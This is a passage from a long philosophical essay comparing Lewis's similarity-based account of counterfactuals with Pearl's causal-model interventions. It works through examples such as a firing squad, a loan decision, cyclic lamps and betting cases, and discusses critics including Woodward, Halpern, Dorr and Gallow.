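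In the loan example, a lottery win that adds 5 to the applicant's savings meets the four conditions, as long as the applicant keeps the same job. A pay rise does not, because income also affects the lender's decision directly. But the lottery win does not replace the savings equation. Savings still depend on income, and only the remainder changes, from 2.5 to 7.5. *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a later, stricter version of the conditions. The intervention must be the only cause of X, as it is when Pearl replaces an equation, and the lottery win does not meet that requirement.

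Woodward also requires the change to make sense for the individual that undergoes it. He imagines a variable whose values are trout, kitten and raven. If we have no coherent idea of what it would mean to turn a raven into a kitten, no intervention on that variable is possible. Pearl's notation would still allow someone to write animal := kitten.

The encyclopedia entry calls Pearl's kind of intervention a "setting" intervention and contrasts it with one that must be possible, though only in a weak sense. For Woodward, an intervention is possible if we can use a well-grounded theory to describe it coherently and work out its results. The moon's gravity causes the tides, for example, but there may be no physical way to change its pull without also disturbing the tides by another route. A massive object that moved the moon would have its own effect on the sea. Woodward still accepts the causal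 claim, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the tides if the moon's pull alone were different.

This brings him close to Pearl, who does not always treat interventions as only replacements of equations either. Pearl has written that in a model of the whole universe "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing would be left outside it to intervene. But one could still replace an equation in such a model, so Pearl seems to require here that something could carry out the change.

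### Changing one equation and keeping the rest

Pearl's method assumes that the equations are autonomous. Each describes a separate mechanism that can be disrupted without disrupting the others. In the firing squad, A's refusal to shoot must not change whether B obeys orders.

That could be wrong in two ways. One is that B might lower his rifle if he saw A refuse to fire. The equation B := C would then be incorrect, because B's shot also depends on A's, but this mistake is fairly easy to fix. With the corrected equation, B := C and A, the prisoner would have lived if A had not fired.

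The harder case is when whatever changes one mechanism also changes another. Intervening on the applicant's income leaves the savings rule unchanged, but a better-paid job in an expensive city might cut the share the applicant saves from 30 per cent to 20. We would then be describing someone with the city salary and the old savings habits. We could fix this by adding a variable for where the applicant lives, but only if we knew that location affected saving.

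### Similarity or equations?

Pearl argues that Lewis's theory leaves open which measure of similarity would fit people's ordinary judgments about cause and effect, and how a person or a computer could represent a ranking of whole worlds and calculate with it. Lewis's 1979 criteria address the first question, but Pearl calls their priorities "post-hoc" and objects that they still lead to counterintuitive results. Elga's egg is a later example.

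Pearl observes that people quickly agree about counterfactuals. Most reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", for example, although they know little about Oswald or about Texas in the 1960s. He infers that they share some compact way of representing what depends on what. Equations are a plausible candidate because a handful of them can settle many counterfactuals, but Pearl himself describes the evidence that people reason this way as mixed.

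His method also deals quickly with Fine's example of Nixon and the button. The intervention replaces the equation that determines whether Nixon presses the button. The wire is intact in the actual world and the intervention doesn't change it, so the signal gets through and war follows. A broken wire would be an extra change that the antecedent doesn't require. Pearl doesn't need to weigh the size of a miracle against the amount of matching history.

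Pearl accepts that worlds can be ranked by similarity, but he claims that the ranking comes from the causal model and so cannot be the foundation of the theory. He shows that his procedure is equivalent to a way of shifting probability between possible worlds, provided that worlds with the same history count as equally similar and receive probability in proportion to what they had before.

Some philosophers share Pearl's doubts about similarity. Hájek argues in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that the appeals to "the most" and to "similar" both have structural problems. But part of Pearl's complaint concerns a task the theory was not originally meant to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals, philosophers developed similarity analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and were not at first trying to say which particular ones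 are true.

An obvious objection to Pearl is that someone has to supply the equations, and observation alone may not show which equations are right. In the model with X, Y and Z, substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z := 2X + U_Y + U_Z. If we use this in place of the original equation for Z, the model gives the same X, Y and Z as before for any exogenous values, so no amount of passive observation could distinguish the two models. But Y no longer appears in the equation for Z, so in the new model, had Y been 3, Z would have stayed at 2 instead of rising to 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability makes the same point with a general pair of linear models. An experiment that set Y could show which of our two models is right.

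The modeller also has to choose the variables. Suppose the modeller leaves rifleman B out of the firing squad model and writes D := A. This equation fits every execution in which both riflemen obey, since they fire together. But it implies that the prisoner would have lived if A had not fired, when B's shot would still have killed him.

More data of the same kind would not correct either mistake. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and get the highest grades. Able students may work faster, so it would be a mistake to advise struggling students to work less. They argue that deciding which causal model is plausible requires either expert knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. They add that a causal model may depend on its user's goals and perspective. If so, two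 people with different purposes could reach different counterfactuals about the same event, much as Lewis's speakers can disagree about which weapons Caesar would have used in Korea.

Pearl's equations still have an advantage over a similarity ordering because we can test many of them. Researchers could check the savings rule by following people who receive a pay rise, but no experiment could show how to weigh a small miracle against a matching past. Lewis could not have started from such equations, though, because they already specify what causes what, and he hoped to define causation.

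## Do the two accounts ever disagree?

For most everyday counterfactuals, Lewis and Pearl give the same answer. For "had rifleman A not fired, the prisoner would still have died", Lewis would imagine a small miracle in A's brain, and Pearl would replace the equation that determines whether A fires. Either way, B still fires and the prisoner dies. Both keep the past fixed or nearly fixed, break one regularity in one place, and let the effects follow. Pearl calls replacing an equation a "mini-surgery" and likens it to Lewis's "little miracle".

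In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward suggests that Lewis's account does so well because its odd-looking priorities pick out roughly the relationships that hold up under interventions, which are the ones people can use to control things. He adds that the two approaches still diverge in some cases. They differ over which counterfactuals follow from which, and over whether counterfactuals can explain what causation is.

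### Models without loops

A logic of counterfactuals is a set of rules for deriving some counterfactuals from others, whatever the facts are. In 1998, David Galles and Pearl compared the logic of causal models with Lewis's. They identified three properties of interventions:

- Effectiveness: if we set X to x, then X equals x.
- Composition: if setting X to x would make W equal w and Y equal y, then setting X to x and W to w together would also make Y equal y.
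- Reversibility: suppose that setting X to x and W to w would make Y equal y, and that setting X to x and Y to y would make W equal w. Then setting X to x alone would make Y equal y.

The loan example illustrates composition. If income had been 85, savings would have been 28 and the loan would have been approved, so setting income to 85 and savings to 28 would also have led to approval.

Effectiveness and composition hold on Lewis's account too, but reversibility does not. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2018) gives a similarity ordering over three variables that violates it. We can retell the example with a couple, Ann and Ben, on an evening when there was no party. The closest world with a party is one where both stay at home, and the next closest is one where both go. Worlds where only one goes are further away. So if there had been a party and Ann had gone,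 Ben would have gone, and if there had been a party and Ben had gone, Ann would have gone. But if there had been a party, neither would have gone.

This couple seems possible, but no causal model without loops can represent them. A model has no loops if we can list its variables so that none affects an earlier one. If Ann comes before Ben in the list, making Ben go cannot change what Ann does, so she stays at home. If Ben comes first, he likewise stays at home when we make Ann go.

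Galles and Pearl concluded that causal models without loops add no restrictions to those in Lewis's framework. Halpern objects that their results support the opposite conclusion, because they showed that such models obey all of Lewis's axioms that they considered relevant and also obey reversibility, which Lewis's framework does not guarantee. Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant to restrict Lewis's framework to loop-free cases too, but neither he nor Galles had defined a loop-free similarity ordering.

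Halpern defines "loop-free" for orderings that have a world for every combination of values and no ties for closeness. Such an ordering is loop-free if we can list the variables so that supposing a value for a later variable, on top of whatever else we suppose, never changes an earlier one. The ordering for Ann and Ben isn't loop-free, whichever of them we list first. With this definition Pearl's claim is correct, because exactly the same statements are valid for loop-free causal models and for loop-free orderings.

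The proof converts causal models into orderings of worlds by closeness, and back. To get an ordering from a causal model, Halpern treats each combination of values as a world and counts the solution to the altered equations as the closest one. In his example, lightning struck a forest, an arsonist dropped a match, and the forest burned. The closest world without the match still has lightning, and it has a fire if either cause was enough but not if the fire needed both. To get a causal model from an ordering, he goes through the variables in sequence and uses the ordering to find what value each would have had for every combination of earlier values.

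Since the conversion works in both directions, the mathematics alone does not settle Pearl's claim that the causal model is more basic than similarity.

### Three lamps

The correspondence breaks down for some models with loops. We can picture the three variables in Halpern's main example as lamps:

- Lamp 1 is on exactly when lamp 3 is on and lamp 2 is off.
- Lamp 2 is on exactly when lamp 1 is on and lamp 3 is off.
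- Lamp 3 is on exactly when lamp 2 is on and lamp 1 is off.

These equations are cyclic, but they have only one solution, with every lamp off. They also have exactly one solution after any intervention. If we switch on lamp 1, lamp 2 comes on and lamp 3 stays off. Likewise, if we switch on lamp 2, only lamp 3 comes on with it, and if we switch on lamp 3, only lamp 1 does.

No similarity ordering can give all three results. If lamp 1 is on in a closest world where at least one lamp is on, then that world is also a closest world where lamp 1 is on, so lamp 2 is on and lamp 3 is off. But it is then also a closest world where lamp 2 is on, so lamp 3 must be on, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if we start from lamp 2 or lamp 3.

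This argument supposes that lamp 1, lamp 2 or lamp 3 is on. Pearl's causal models do not allow antecedents with "or", so Galles and Pearl had set aside one of Lewis's axioms as irrelevant. Halpern shows that this was a mistake. The three counterfactuals about the lamps do not contain "or", nor does the conclusion that they cannot all be true, but the proof has to use statements that do. In his version of Lewis's logic, the proof needs the axiom that if C would have been true had A been true, and would also have been true had B been true, then C would have been true had A or B been true.

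Models that have loops but always have a single solution are neither a special case of Lewis's framework nor a generalisation of it, because they satisfy reversibility, which some orderings violate, and allow the lamps example, which every ordering rules out. This probably matters little in practice. Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that needs such a model, and suspects that they are not good models of causation. Some equations in physics are circular, such as those connecting pressure and volume, but a modeller may be able to remove the circle by including time. Other models with loops have several solutions after an intervention, which Lewis could treat as several worlds tied for closest.

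Zhang (2013), in *A Lewisian Logic of Causal Counterfactuals*, identifies the causal models that obey the principles of Lewis's logic. According to Halpern, these models must meet two conditions. First, the equations must have at least one solution for any values of the exogenous variables. Second, if Y equals y in some solution after an intervention, also setting Y to y must not add solutions.

In 1968 Robert Stalnaker published a theory much like Lewis's, except that it assumed a single closest world, while Lewis's allows several. Zhang's logic differs from Galles and Pearl's in the same way, since it allows several solutions and theirs assumes only one. Still, a model can meet Zhang's conditions without matching any similarity ordering. Every model with unique solutions, including the lamps, meets them because the conditions concern Lewis's axioms only in the form that causal models can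 express.

### "Had A or B been so"

Pearl thinks there is good reason to leave "or" out of causal models. He imagines diners who had a terrible meal and say they should have asked their taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Suppose that drivers, left to choose, take 80 per cent of customers to the first restaurant and 10 per cent to each of the others. These figures don't establish that drivers told to avoid the first would have gone to the other two equally often.

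But suppose that one driver in ten always takes diners to the third restaurant, while the others go to the first restaurant eight times in nine and to the second the rest of the time. The overall percentages are the same. If these drivers had to avoid the first restaurant but otherwise kept to their habits, one in ten would still go to the third and the others would always go to the second, so the diners would have had a 90 per cent chance of eating at the second restaurant, not 50.

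Pearl could fill the gap by shifting probability from each world to the closest worlds where the antecedent holds. He shows that this amounts to assuming a particular policy for choosing between the options, which may not be the one the speaker has in mind. He therefore regards his theory's lack of an answer in such cases as a "wise warning" that they are ambiguous.

Lewis's account does give an answer, but not always the one people expect. Most people infer from "the light would be on if either the left or the right switch were up" that the light would be on if the left switch were up. This does not follow on Lewis's account, because only the right switch may be up in all the closest worlds where either switch is up.

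The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an example in Lewis's favour from Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen. It seems true that if Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis, but nobody infers from this that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis.

An experiment by Ivano Ciardelli and colleagues, also described in the encyclopedia, is harder to explain on Lewis's account. A light is on exactly when two switches, A and B, are in the same position, and both are now up. Speakers were much more willing to accept that the light would be off if A or B were down than that it would be off if A and B weren't both up. The two antecedents are logically equivalent, so they hold at the same worlds, and on Lewis's account the two counterfactuals must be true or false together. The effect may depend on the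 exact phrasing, according to the encyclopedia.

In 2012, the philosopher R. A. Briggs extended causal models to more complex antecedents. Rosella and Sprenger (2022), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, use the same idea to assign probabilities to such counterfactuals. They consider the submodels that would make the antecedent true. On this approach, "had we gone to the second or third restaurant, the food would have been good" is true only if the food would have been good at each. This supports the inference about the light switches, but it also makes the sentence about Spain false, because one of the submodels has Spain on the Allied side.

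In *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, Günther makes a similar extension for a different purpose, to allow for causes of the form "A or B". In *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter finds several wrong predictions in a theory from Ciardelli and colleagues that combines interventions with a new treatment of "or". He thinks they reflect a general problem for theories based on interventions, since antecedents often leave too much unspecified.

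An antecedent that gives a range of values raises the same difficulty. Woodward's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3". Suppose that at the closest world where X is in that range, X is 1.5 and Y is 3, but no other value in the range makes Y equal 3. Lewis has to call the counterfactual true, but Woodward calls it false because most ways of bringing X into the range would not make Y equal 3. He thinks this is the better answer. "Had your income been higher, you would have been approved" is false on both accounts, in Woodward's case because some higher incomes are still too low.

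### The obedient soldier

Briggs also found that the extended causal models break one of the most basic rules of logic, modus ponens, which allows us to infer C from "if A, then C" together with A. In Briggs's example, a captain orders a loyal and accurate soldier to shoot a prisoner. The soldier shoots and the prisoner dies. Consider this sentence:

If the soldier had shot, then even if the captain had not given the order, the prisoner would have died.

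It seems true that if the soldier had shot, then if the captain had not given the order, the prisoner would still have died, because the soldier is accurate. The soldier did shoot, so by modus ponens, if the captain had not given the order, the prisoner would still have died. That seems false, because a loyal soldier would not have fired without an order.

A causal model gives these answers. To suppose that the soldier had shot, we replace the equation that makes the shot depend on the order. Every variable keeps its actual value, because the soldier did shoot. But the shot no longer depends on the order, so when we then suppose that there was no order, the soldier still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If we skip the first supposition, the soldier's equation stays in place, so without an order there is no shot and the prisoner lives.

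On Lewis's account, supposing something that is already true changes nothing. No other world is as close to the actual world as it is to itself, so the closest world where the soldier shot is the actual one. In the actual world, it is false that the prisoner would have died without the order, so the whole nested sentence is false too. Lewis keeps modus ponens by rejecting that sentence as a premise, although it sounds true.

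People naturally hear the sentence as "if the soldier had shot and the captain had not given the order, the prisoner would have died". In a causal model, the two sentences are equivalent when their suppositions concern different variables, because replacing two equations one after the other has the same result as replacing both at once. Lewis's logic does not treat them as equivalent. Allan Gibbard proved in 1981 that, given some standard assumptions, a theory with both modus ponens and a general equivalence of this kind reduces "if A, then C" to "A is false or C is true". Every counterfactual with a false antecedent would then be true. A theory therefore usually cannot keep both, and the soldier's case shows the drawback of giving up either.

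Some philosophers have tried to limit this problem. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* keeps the causal models and considers replacing closeness with a revised version of a theory by Vann McGee, who had found similar counterexamples to modus ponens. Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, replies to Briggs and argues that theories based strictly on interventions have their own limits. The dispute is about counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals, so it does not affect a simple statement such as the one in the lender's letter.

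### Can counterfactuals explain causation?

Lewis hoped to use counterfactuals to define causation without mentioning causes. Woodward gives up that hope. His conditions for an intervention refer to causes, so a definition of causation that uses them is circular.

Woodward denies that the circle is vicious. To find out whether X causes Y, we need to know that the intervention changes X and does not affect Y by another route, but we do not need to know already whether X causes Y. For example, we can nail a barometer's dial in place without knowing whether barometers cause storms. If we had to know that first, it would be hard to see how experiments could teach anyone about causes.

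He also points out that a circular account can still conflict with rival accounts. On his view, a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, because watering would have saved it. Some other theories require a continuous process that carries energy or another conserved quantity from cause to effect, and on those theories the failure is not a cause.

Pearl's definition of an intervention is more open to the charge of circularity because it leaves all the other equations in place, including those that connect X to its effects. Using it to define what it means for X to cause Y would assume the answer. This is less of a problem for Pearl, who takes the equations as given.

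If we treated an intervention as simple arithmetic, where we put in a value for one variable and calculate the rest, we could not tell cause from effect. Woodward credits this point to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*. We could rewrite the equation that relates the moon's pull to the tides so that the pull depends on the tides. We could then put in different tides and calculate different pulls, but this would not show that the tides cause the moon's pull.

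Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, separate counterfactuals from interventions altogether. They give axioms for probabilities over several worlds at once and reject Pearl's ladder, which places counterfactuals above interventions. Such axioms limit how the probabilities can fit together, but someone still has to choose the probabilities themselves.

### Woodward's cases against miracles

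In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward argued that Lewis's miracles sometimes give the wrong answers. If they always gave the right ones, nobody would need interventions to define causation.

One of his cases has the structure of a larger firing squad. Suppose that the captain's signal makes twenty riflemen fire and also makes a drummer start to play. If none of the riflemen had fired, the drummer would presumably still have played, because he follows the captain and not the riflemen. But stopping the riflemen separately would take twenty small miracles, which together amount to a big one. A single small miracle that stops the captain's signal would stop them all. By Lewis's criteria, the closest world is therefore one without the signal, where the drummer is silent.

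Pruss's thousand devices raise much the same problem. Woodward avoids it because stopping the captain affects the drummer by a route that does not go through the riflemen, so it is not an intervention on the riflemen with respect to the drummer.

In his other case, a driver is in the left lane of an unfamiliar freeway when the exit appears on the right. The driver cannot get across in time and is late for an appointment. Being in the left lane caused the delay. But if a miracle moves the car into the right lane at the last instant, other drivers may swerve or crash into it, and the displaced air will rush noisily. The driver might well miss the exit anyway.

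Lewis wanted the miracle to happen earlier, so that the car could change lanes normally. Woodward doubts that Lewis's criteria require this, since a later miracle preserves more of the actual past. More miracles could keep the other drivers calm and the air still, but together they would again add up to a big miracle. An intervention can be as complicated as necessary, as long as it affects the driver's arrival only through the choice of lane. Pearl's version avoids the problem more simply, by setting the lane to "right" without saying how the car got there. If the model has no variables for startled drivers, they can't affect the result.

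### Glynn's defence of miracles

Glynn (2013), in *Of Miracles and Interventions*, argues that causal models work just as well with miracles as with interventions, so reduction remains a reasonable hope. An earlier draft of the paper answers Woodward's cases one by one. For cases like the firing squad, Glynn stipulates that a separate small miracle prevents each event, however many that takes, so the drummer still plays. A similar stipulation, that the past matches ours until just before the event, deals with objections like Elga's egg. Both stipulations are stated in terms of times and laws, without mentioning causes.

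The freeway needs more, because even a miracle in the right place can have side effects. An earlier miracle is not always safe either, since it might interfere with something that influences both the event and its supposed effect. Glynn therefore puts the miracle at the time of the event and proposes a new definition. An event c causes a later event e exactly when there is some set of actual events or absences between them such that e does not occur in worlds where:

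- everything matches the actual world until the time of c;
- the smallest miracle that can prevent c then does so;
- every member of the set still occurs, with the help of further small miracles if necessary.

In the freeway example, the set includes the absence of any collision, swerving drivers or rushing air. If we hold these fixed, a car in the right lane reaches the exit and the driver is on time. So being in the left lane caused the delay.

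Glynn has an independent reason for holding events fixed in this way. Suppose one gunman kills a victim, and a second would have done so if the first had not fired. The first shot caused the death, although the victim would have died without it. If we hold fixed that the second gunman did not fire, the death depends on the first shot. Woodward treats such cases the same way, except that he uses an intervention to keep the second gunman from firing.

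Glynn's proposal gives up Lewis's single theory of counterfactuals, which was supposed to determine the right worlds. It also gives up the possibility of backward causation, which Lewis left open. Glynn argues that someone who only wants a definition of causation needs neither.

Woodward replies to Glynn, and to a similar 2012 proposal by Alexander Reutlinger, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*. He argues that Glynn underestimates how much the two treatments differ in what they imply about particular cases and in their formal constraints. He doubts that Lewis's terms alone can describe every route by which one variable affects another. He also asks how anyone would know where to put the miracles without already having causal information. In his view, the circularity of his own account is part of why it works.

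The question of where to put the miracles is a weaker objection to Glynn's definition than to its use. The definition requires only that a suitable set of events exists, so a causal claim can be true even if nobody has found the set. But when we apply the definition to the freeway, we include the absence of a collision because we know that a collision would have delayed the car, which is causal knowledge. Glynn may therefore be right that causation can be defined without circularity, but working out a particular answer still requires the kind of information that Pearl puts into his equations.

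## Could the past change instead of the laws?

We could keep every law and let earlier conditions be different, instead of breaking a law as Lewis does or replacing an equation as Pearl does. People sometimes do this in conversation. Someone at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement might say, "If I had jumped, I would have died." A friend who knows that this person wants to live could reply that they would only have jumped with a safety net in place. Both can be right, on different readings. The first speaker keeps the bare pavement, while the friend backtracks, reasoning from the jump to what must have led to it.

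Frank Jackson published this example in 1977. It leaves open what would have happened on the first speaker's reading if the world is deterministic. Lewis answers that a small miracle would have occurred shortly before the jump. Dorr argues that even on this reading there would have been no miracle, and that the past would instead have been very slightly different all the way back.

### Frank's glass of water

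Dorr imagines a philosopher of physics, Frank, who has spent his career defending a simple, true deterministic law, L. In a public debate, his opponent Nancy claims that L has isolated exceptions. L and the actual past together entail that there is no glass of water on Frank's lectern. So if the past would have been exactly the same had someone put a glass there, L would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. Even a miracle as small as Lewis's would make L false, because L allows no exceptions.

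This would also affect what Frank can regret. To regret an action, people normally have to think things would have gone better without it. If Frank accepts Lewis's account and cares about his career above all, then after any foolish act he can tell himself that his life's work would have been wrong if he had acted differently. His decisions would suffer too. Suppose he buys ten lottery tickets whenever he leaves home and expects to do so again. He should then think that if he didn't buy the tickets, L would be false, which gives him a reason to buy them.

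A defender of Lewis could try the same argument in reverse, with someone who has devoted a career to a claim about the distant past. Together with the laws, that claim would have to rule out a glass of water on a particular lectern. A direct description of the early universe could do that only by giving too many quantities, to too many decimal places, for anyone to grasp. Dorr therefore invents Lavinia, who defends the indirect claim that the first million years of history, together with L, entail that there is no glass on her lectern. She would have been wrong if someone had put a glass there, but this hardly seems strange given the claim she chose to defend.

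The argument therefore depends on the laws being simple and the past complicated. Dorr accepts that the past might stay fixed instead of the laws in a world with extremely complex laws and simple initial conditions, if there could be one.

### A slightly different past

On Dorr's view, if you had blinked once more a moment ago, the early universe would have been different, but he argues that only microscopic details would have changed. People constantly rely on facts about the past when they use counterfactuals. For example, they might say that if John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months. This requires John's earlier breakfasts to stay the same, but not the exact position of every particle.

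Lewis had doubted that such a past was possible. Small differences tend to grow, so he found it hard to imagine two worlds with the same laws staying almost alike for long. Dorr replies that in the deterministic theories physicists take seriously, later states depend continuously on the initial state. So for any finite stretch of history and any margin of difference, a world that starts close enough to the actual one will stay within that margin throughout.

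This establishes that nearly matching worlds exist, but not that any of them contains an extra blink. For that, Dorr uses the sensitivity that worried Lewis: small differences grow quickly, so worlds that were almost identical to ours until a moment ago can vary widely now. Among the worlds that closely match ours until someone spins a roulette wheel, we should expect each number to come up in some of them. Similarly, we should expect a person's neurons to fire in different patterns across such worlds. Dorr supports this with a conjecture from statistical mechanics that, given the present large-scale state, past and future large-scale states are roughly independent. The conjecture is unproven, but physicists use it to derive equations that are very accurate.

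Some antecedents require larger changes. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, it seems the United States would have been left without a president, assuming everyone in the line of succession was there. But the comet would have had to be on a different path for weeks or even years, so astronomers might have seen it coming and ordered an evacuation. Dorr thinks we could accept that the counterfactual is false. Otherwise we could hold fixed the approximate history of the Earth, including what astronomers saw, and suppose that unusual arrangements of air molecules deflected the comet's light whenever they looked. This would break no law, but the story is at least as contrived as a small miracle.

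Another objection is that if the past would have been different had you blinked, your not blinking seems to have caused something in the past. Dorr points out that Lewis cannot easily raise this objection, because Lewis's own transition period already makes the recent past depend on the present. Dorr answers it by denying that counterfactual dependence is always enough for causation. This makes it harder to define causation in terms of counterfactuals, as Lewis hoped to do, although more complicated definitions may still work.

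David Albert and Barry Loewer also keep the laws, but they hold less of history fixed than Dorr does. They hold fixed the large-scale state of the world at the relevant time and the low-entropy beginning of the universe, but not the history in between. Suppose Atlantis existed but left no large-scale traces. Dorr notes that, on their approach, it is probably true that if you had raised your arm, Atlantis would never have existed.

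### Can we keep both?

It would be better still to say that neither the laws nor the past would have been different. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, tries to do this for counterfactuals that hold fixed whatever the antecedent does not causally influence. He starts from a pair of bets adapted from Arif Ahmed. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them, and you must choose one bet:

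| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible bet | $10 | $0 |
| Miracle bet | $1 | $11 |

The sensible bet seems obviously right. But causal decision theory tells people to choose the option that would bring about the best results, and on Lewis's account there would have been a miracle if you had chosen differently. If you take the sensible bet, you get $10, but the miracle bet would have paid $11. If you take the miracle bet, you get $1, but the sensible bet would have paid nothing. The theory therefore recommends the miracle bet, which is better by a dollar in both cases. Dorr's view has the same problem if the bets are about the exact initial conditions of the universe, because on his view those would have been different if you had chosen differently.

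Gallow uses a causal model for each pair of bets. In the first model, your choice and whether a miracle occurs both affect your winnings, but neither affects the other. If we change your choice, there is still no miracle, so the sensible bet is better. The second model replaces the miracle with the initial conditions, which also stay the same when your choice changes.

Gallow still has to show that your choice does not influence whether there is a miracle. On his theory, it does so only if, perhaps together with other variables, it determines whether there is a miracle at all nearby worlds. Suppose you take the sensible bet. You could easily have taken it in a slightly different way, which would have required a miracle if we keep the actual past. You therefore make the same choice at nearby worlds with and without miracles, so the choice doesn't determine whether there is one. Wolfgang Schwarz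 objects in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* that "nearby" then can't mean similar in the ordinary sense, because no world is more like the actual world than the actual world itself.

The laws and the initial conditions together entail your actual choice, so they could not both have stayed the same if you had chosen differently. Gallow accepts that there would have been no miracle and that the initial conditions would have been the same, but he avoids contradiction by denying that we can infer the conjunction from the two separate claims. His theory requires every combination of values for a model's variables to be possible, so no correct model can include your choice, the miracle and the initial conditions together. The theory therefore leaves open whether the conjunction is true.

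Gallow has an independent reason to be wary of combining such claims. Suppose you leave a coin unflipped. No choice of yours would have made it land heads, and none would have made it land tails. But you could have flipped it, and then it would have landed one way or the other. So it was not up to you whether it landed heads or whether it landed tails, but it was up to you whether it landed neither.

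Schwarz finds the result hard to accept in the case of bets. Suppose you are offered a bet that wins you $1 if there is no miracle and loses you $1 if there is one. On Gallow's theory, you should accept it, and you should also accept a second bet on the same terms about the initial conditions. But if the two bets are offered as a package, the theory does not determine whether you should accept, because the package depends on both facts. (Schwarz's figures for the package do not quite match the two separate bets, but the objection does not depend on them.) Gallow holds that it is unclear what anyone should do when a bet depends on both facts. That may be so for a bet offered by itself, but someone who accepts the two separate bets already has the package.

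Another of Schwarz's examples raises a problem within a single model. Suppose the laws contain a constant with two possible values. Given its actual value and the actual initial conditions, an event happened, and you now decline to bet that it didn't. Given the other value and the same initial conditions, the event would not have happened, and you would have accepted the bet. A model can include the initial conditions, your bet, and a variable for whether some law of this general form holds without exception. Every combination of their values is possible, because that variable leaves the value of the constant open. If we hold the initial conditions and the law variable fixed and suppose that you bet, the constant must have its other value, so you win. The model therefore implies that if you had bet that the event didn't happen, it wouldn't have happened, which is the kind of dependence Gallow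 hoped to avoid.

### Does context decide?

Holguín and Teitel think that both sides are looking for a rule that does not exist. They argue that whether we hold the laws or the past fixed varies with the conversation, and that we sometimes hold neither fixed. In the safety net case we suppose that the past was different, but in other cases we suppose large-scale changes in the laws. For example, Fizeau measured the speed of light in the nineteenth century with a rotating toothed wheel. We might say that if he had recorded the same results with a slightly faster wheel, light would have been slightly faster than it is. We could also say that he would have made a mistake somewhere, which would not require any change in the laws.

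They find further examples in *What If?*, a book in which Randall Munroe answers absurd questions scientifically. One question asks what would happen if a pitcher threw a baseball at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Munroe lets the ball reach that speed by magic and then applies normal physics. The result is an explosion that levels everything within about a mile. The magical acceleration is much like one of Lewis's miracles. Nobody imagines that a bizarre coincidence among particles accelerated the ball lawfully, although that would be possible. But someone who can throw a ball at 40 miles an hour might say that a throw from New York would take about 70 hours to reach Los Angeles. That requires us to ignore gravity and air resistance for nearly three days, which is far more than a small miracle.

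An obvious reply is that the last claim is false, because the speaker would probably withdraw it if someone mentioned gravity. Holguín and Teitel compare the claim to saying "Everyone is at the meeting" about a university department. If a colleague points out that Barack Obama isn't there, it would be odd to repeat the sentence, but it was still true as the speaker first meant it.

They agree with Dorr that Frank's case shows we do not always hold the past fixed, but they deny that it shows we always hold the laws fixed. They now suppose that Lavinia is convinced the actual history of the world is the best possible one, and that she cares about this above all else. If the laws stay fixed, any different choice would have required a different history. She would then have the same reason as Frank to do whatever she expects to do, including buying lottery tickets. If that is absurd for Frank,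 it should be absurd for her.

This objection is strong against any rule meant to cover every counterfactual, but weaker against a version of Dorr's view limited to everyday suppositions about what someone might have done. An example with baseballs moving at nearly the speed of light is poor evidence about those suppositions, and Lavinia's priorities are also peculiar. But if context does decide, we need a way to work out the answer once someone has chosen to backtrack.

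### Changing as few background conditions as possible

A causal model lets us change the past instead of the laws. We keep all its equations and look for values of the exogenous variables that make the antecedent true. There may be many such values, so we need a rule for choosing among them. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, Eric Hiddleston's 2005 account makes as few changes to background variables as possible.

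In the firing squad example, the court's order is the only exogenous variable. With the laws held fixed, if rifleman A had not fired, the court would not have given the order and the prisoner would have lived. Pearl deleted A's equation to block this inference from A's action back to the order, but here the calculation is meant to make that inference.

The rule is less decisive in the loan example. Suppose the applicant's savings had been 29 instead of 25, in thousands of dollars. We could leave income at 75 and raise the unexplained remainder of savings from 2.5 to 6.5, which gives a score of 75 + 5 × 29 = 220, just too low for the loan. Or we could leave the remainder at 2.5 and raise income to about 88.3, since 0.3 × 88.3 + 2.5 is about 29. The score is then about 233, and the trained model approves the loan. Each option changes one exogenous variable, so we can't choose between them by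 counting changes. Pearl's intervention gives the first score, because it leaves income alone.

### Probabilities across worlds

Von Kügelgen and colleagues replace the count with probabilities. They write U for the exogenous variables in the actual world and U\* for the same variables in the counterfactual world. The equations are the same in both. The new ingredient is the *backtracking conditional*, P_B(U\* | U), which says how probable each set of counterfactual exogenous values is, given the actual ones. Multiplying it by the ordinary probability of the actual values gives a joint probability for the two worlds:

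P_B(u\*, u) = P(u) × P_B(u\* | u)

Suppose we have observed some facts and want to know what Y would have been had X been x\*. There are three steps:

1. Cross-world abduction: keep only the pairs (u\*, u) in which u produces the observed facts and u\* produces X = x\*. Rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
2. Marginalisation: for each u\*, add up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. This gives a probability for each set of counterfactual exogenous values.
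3. Prediction: use the original equations to work out Y from each u\*, and so find how probable each value of Y is.

Pearl's method uses the antecedent in its second step, to replace an equation, whereas this method uses it in the first step, as if it were evidence about the other world.

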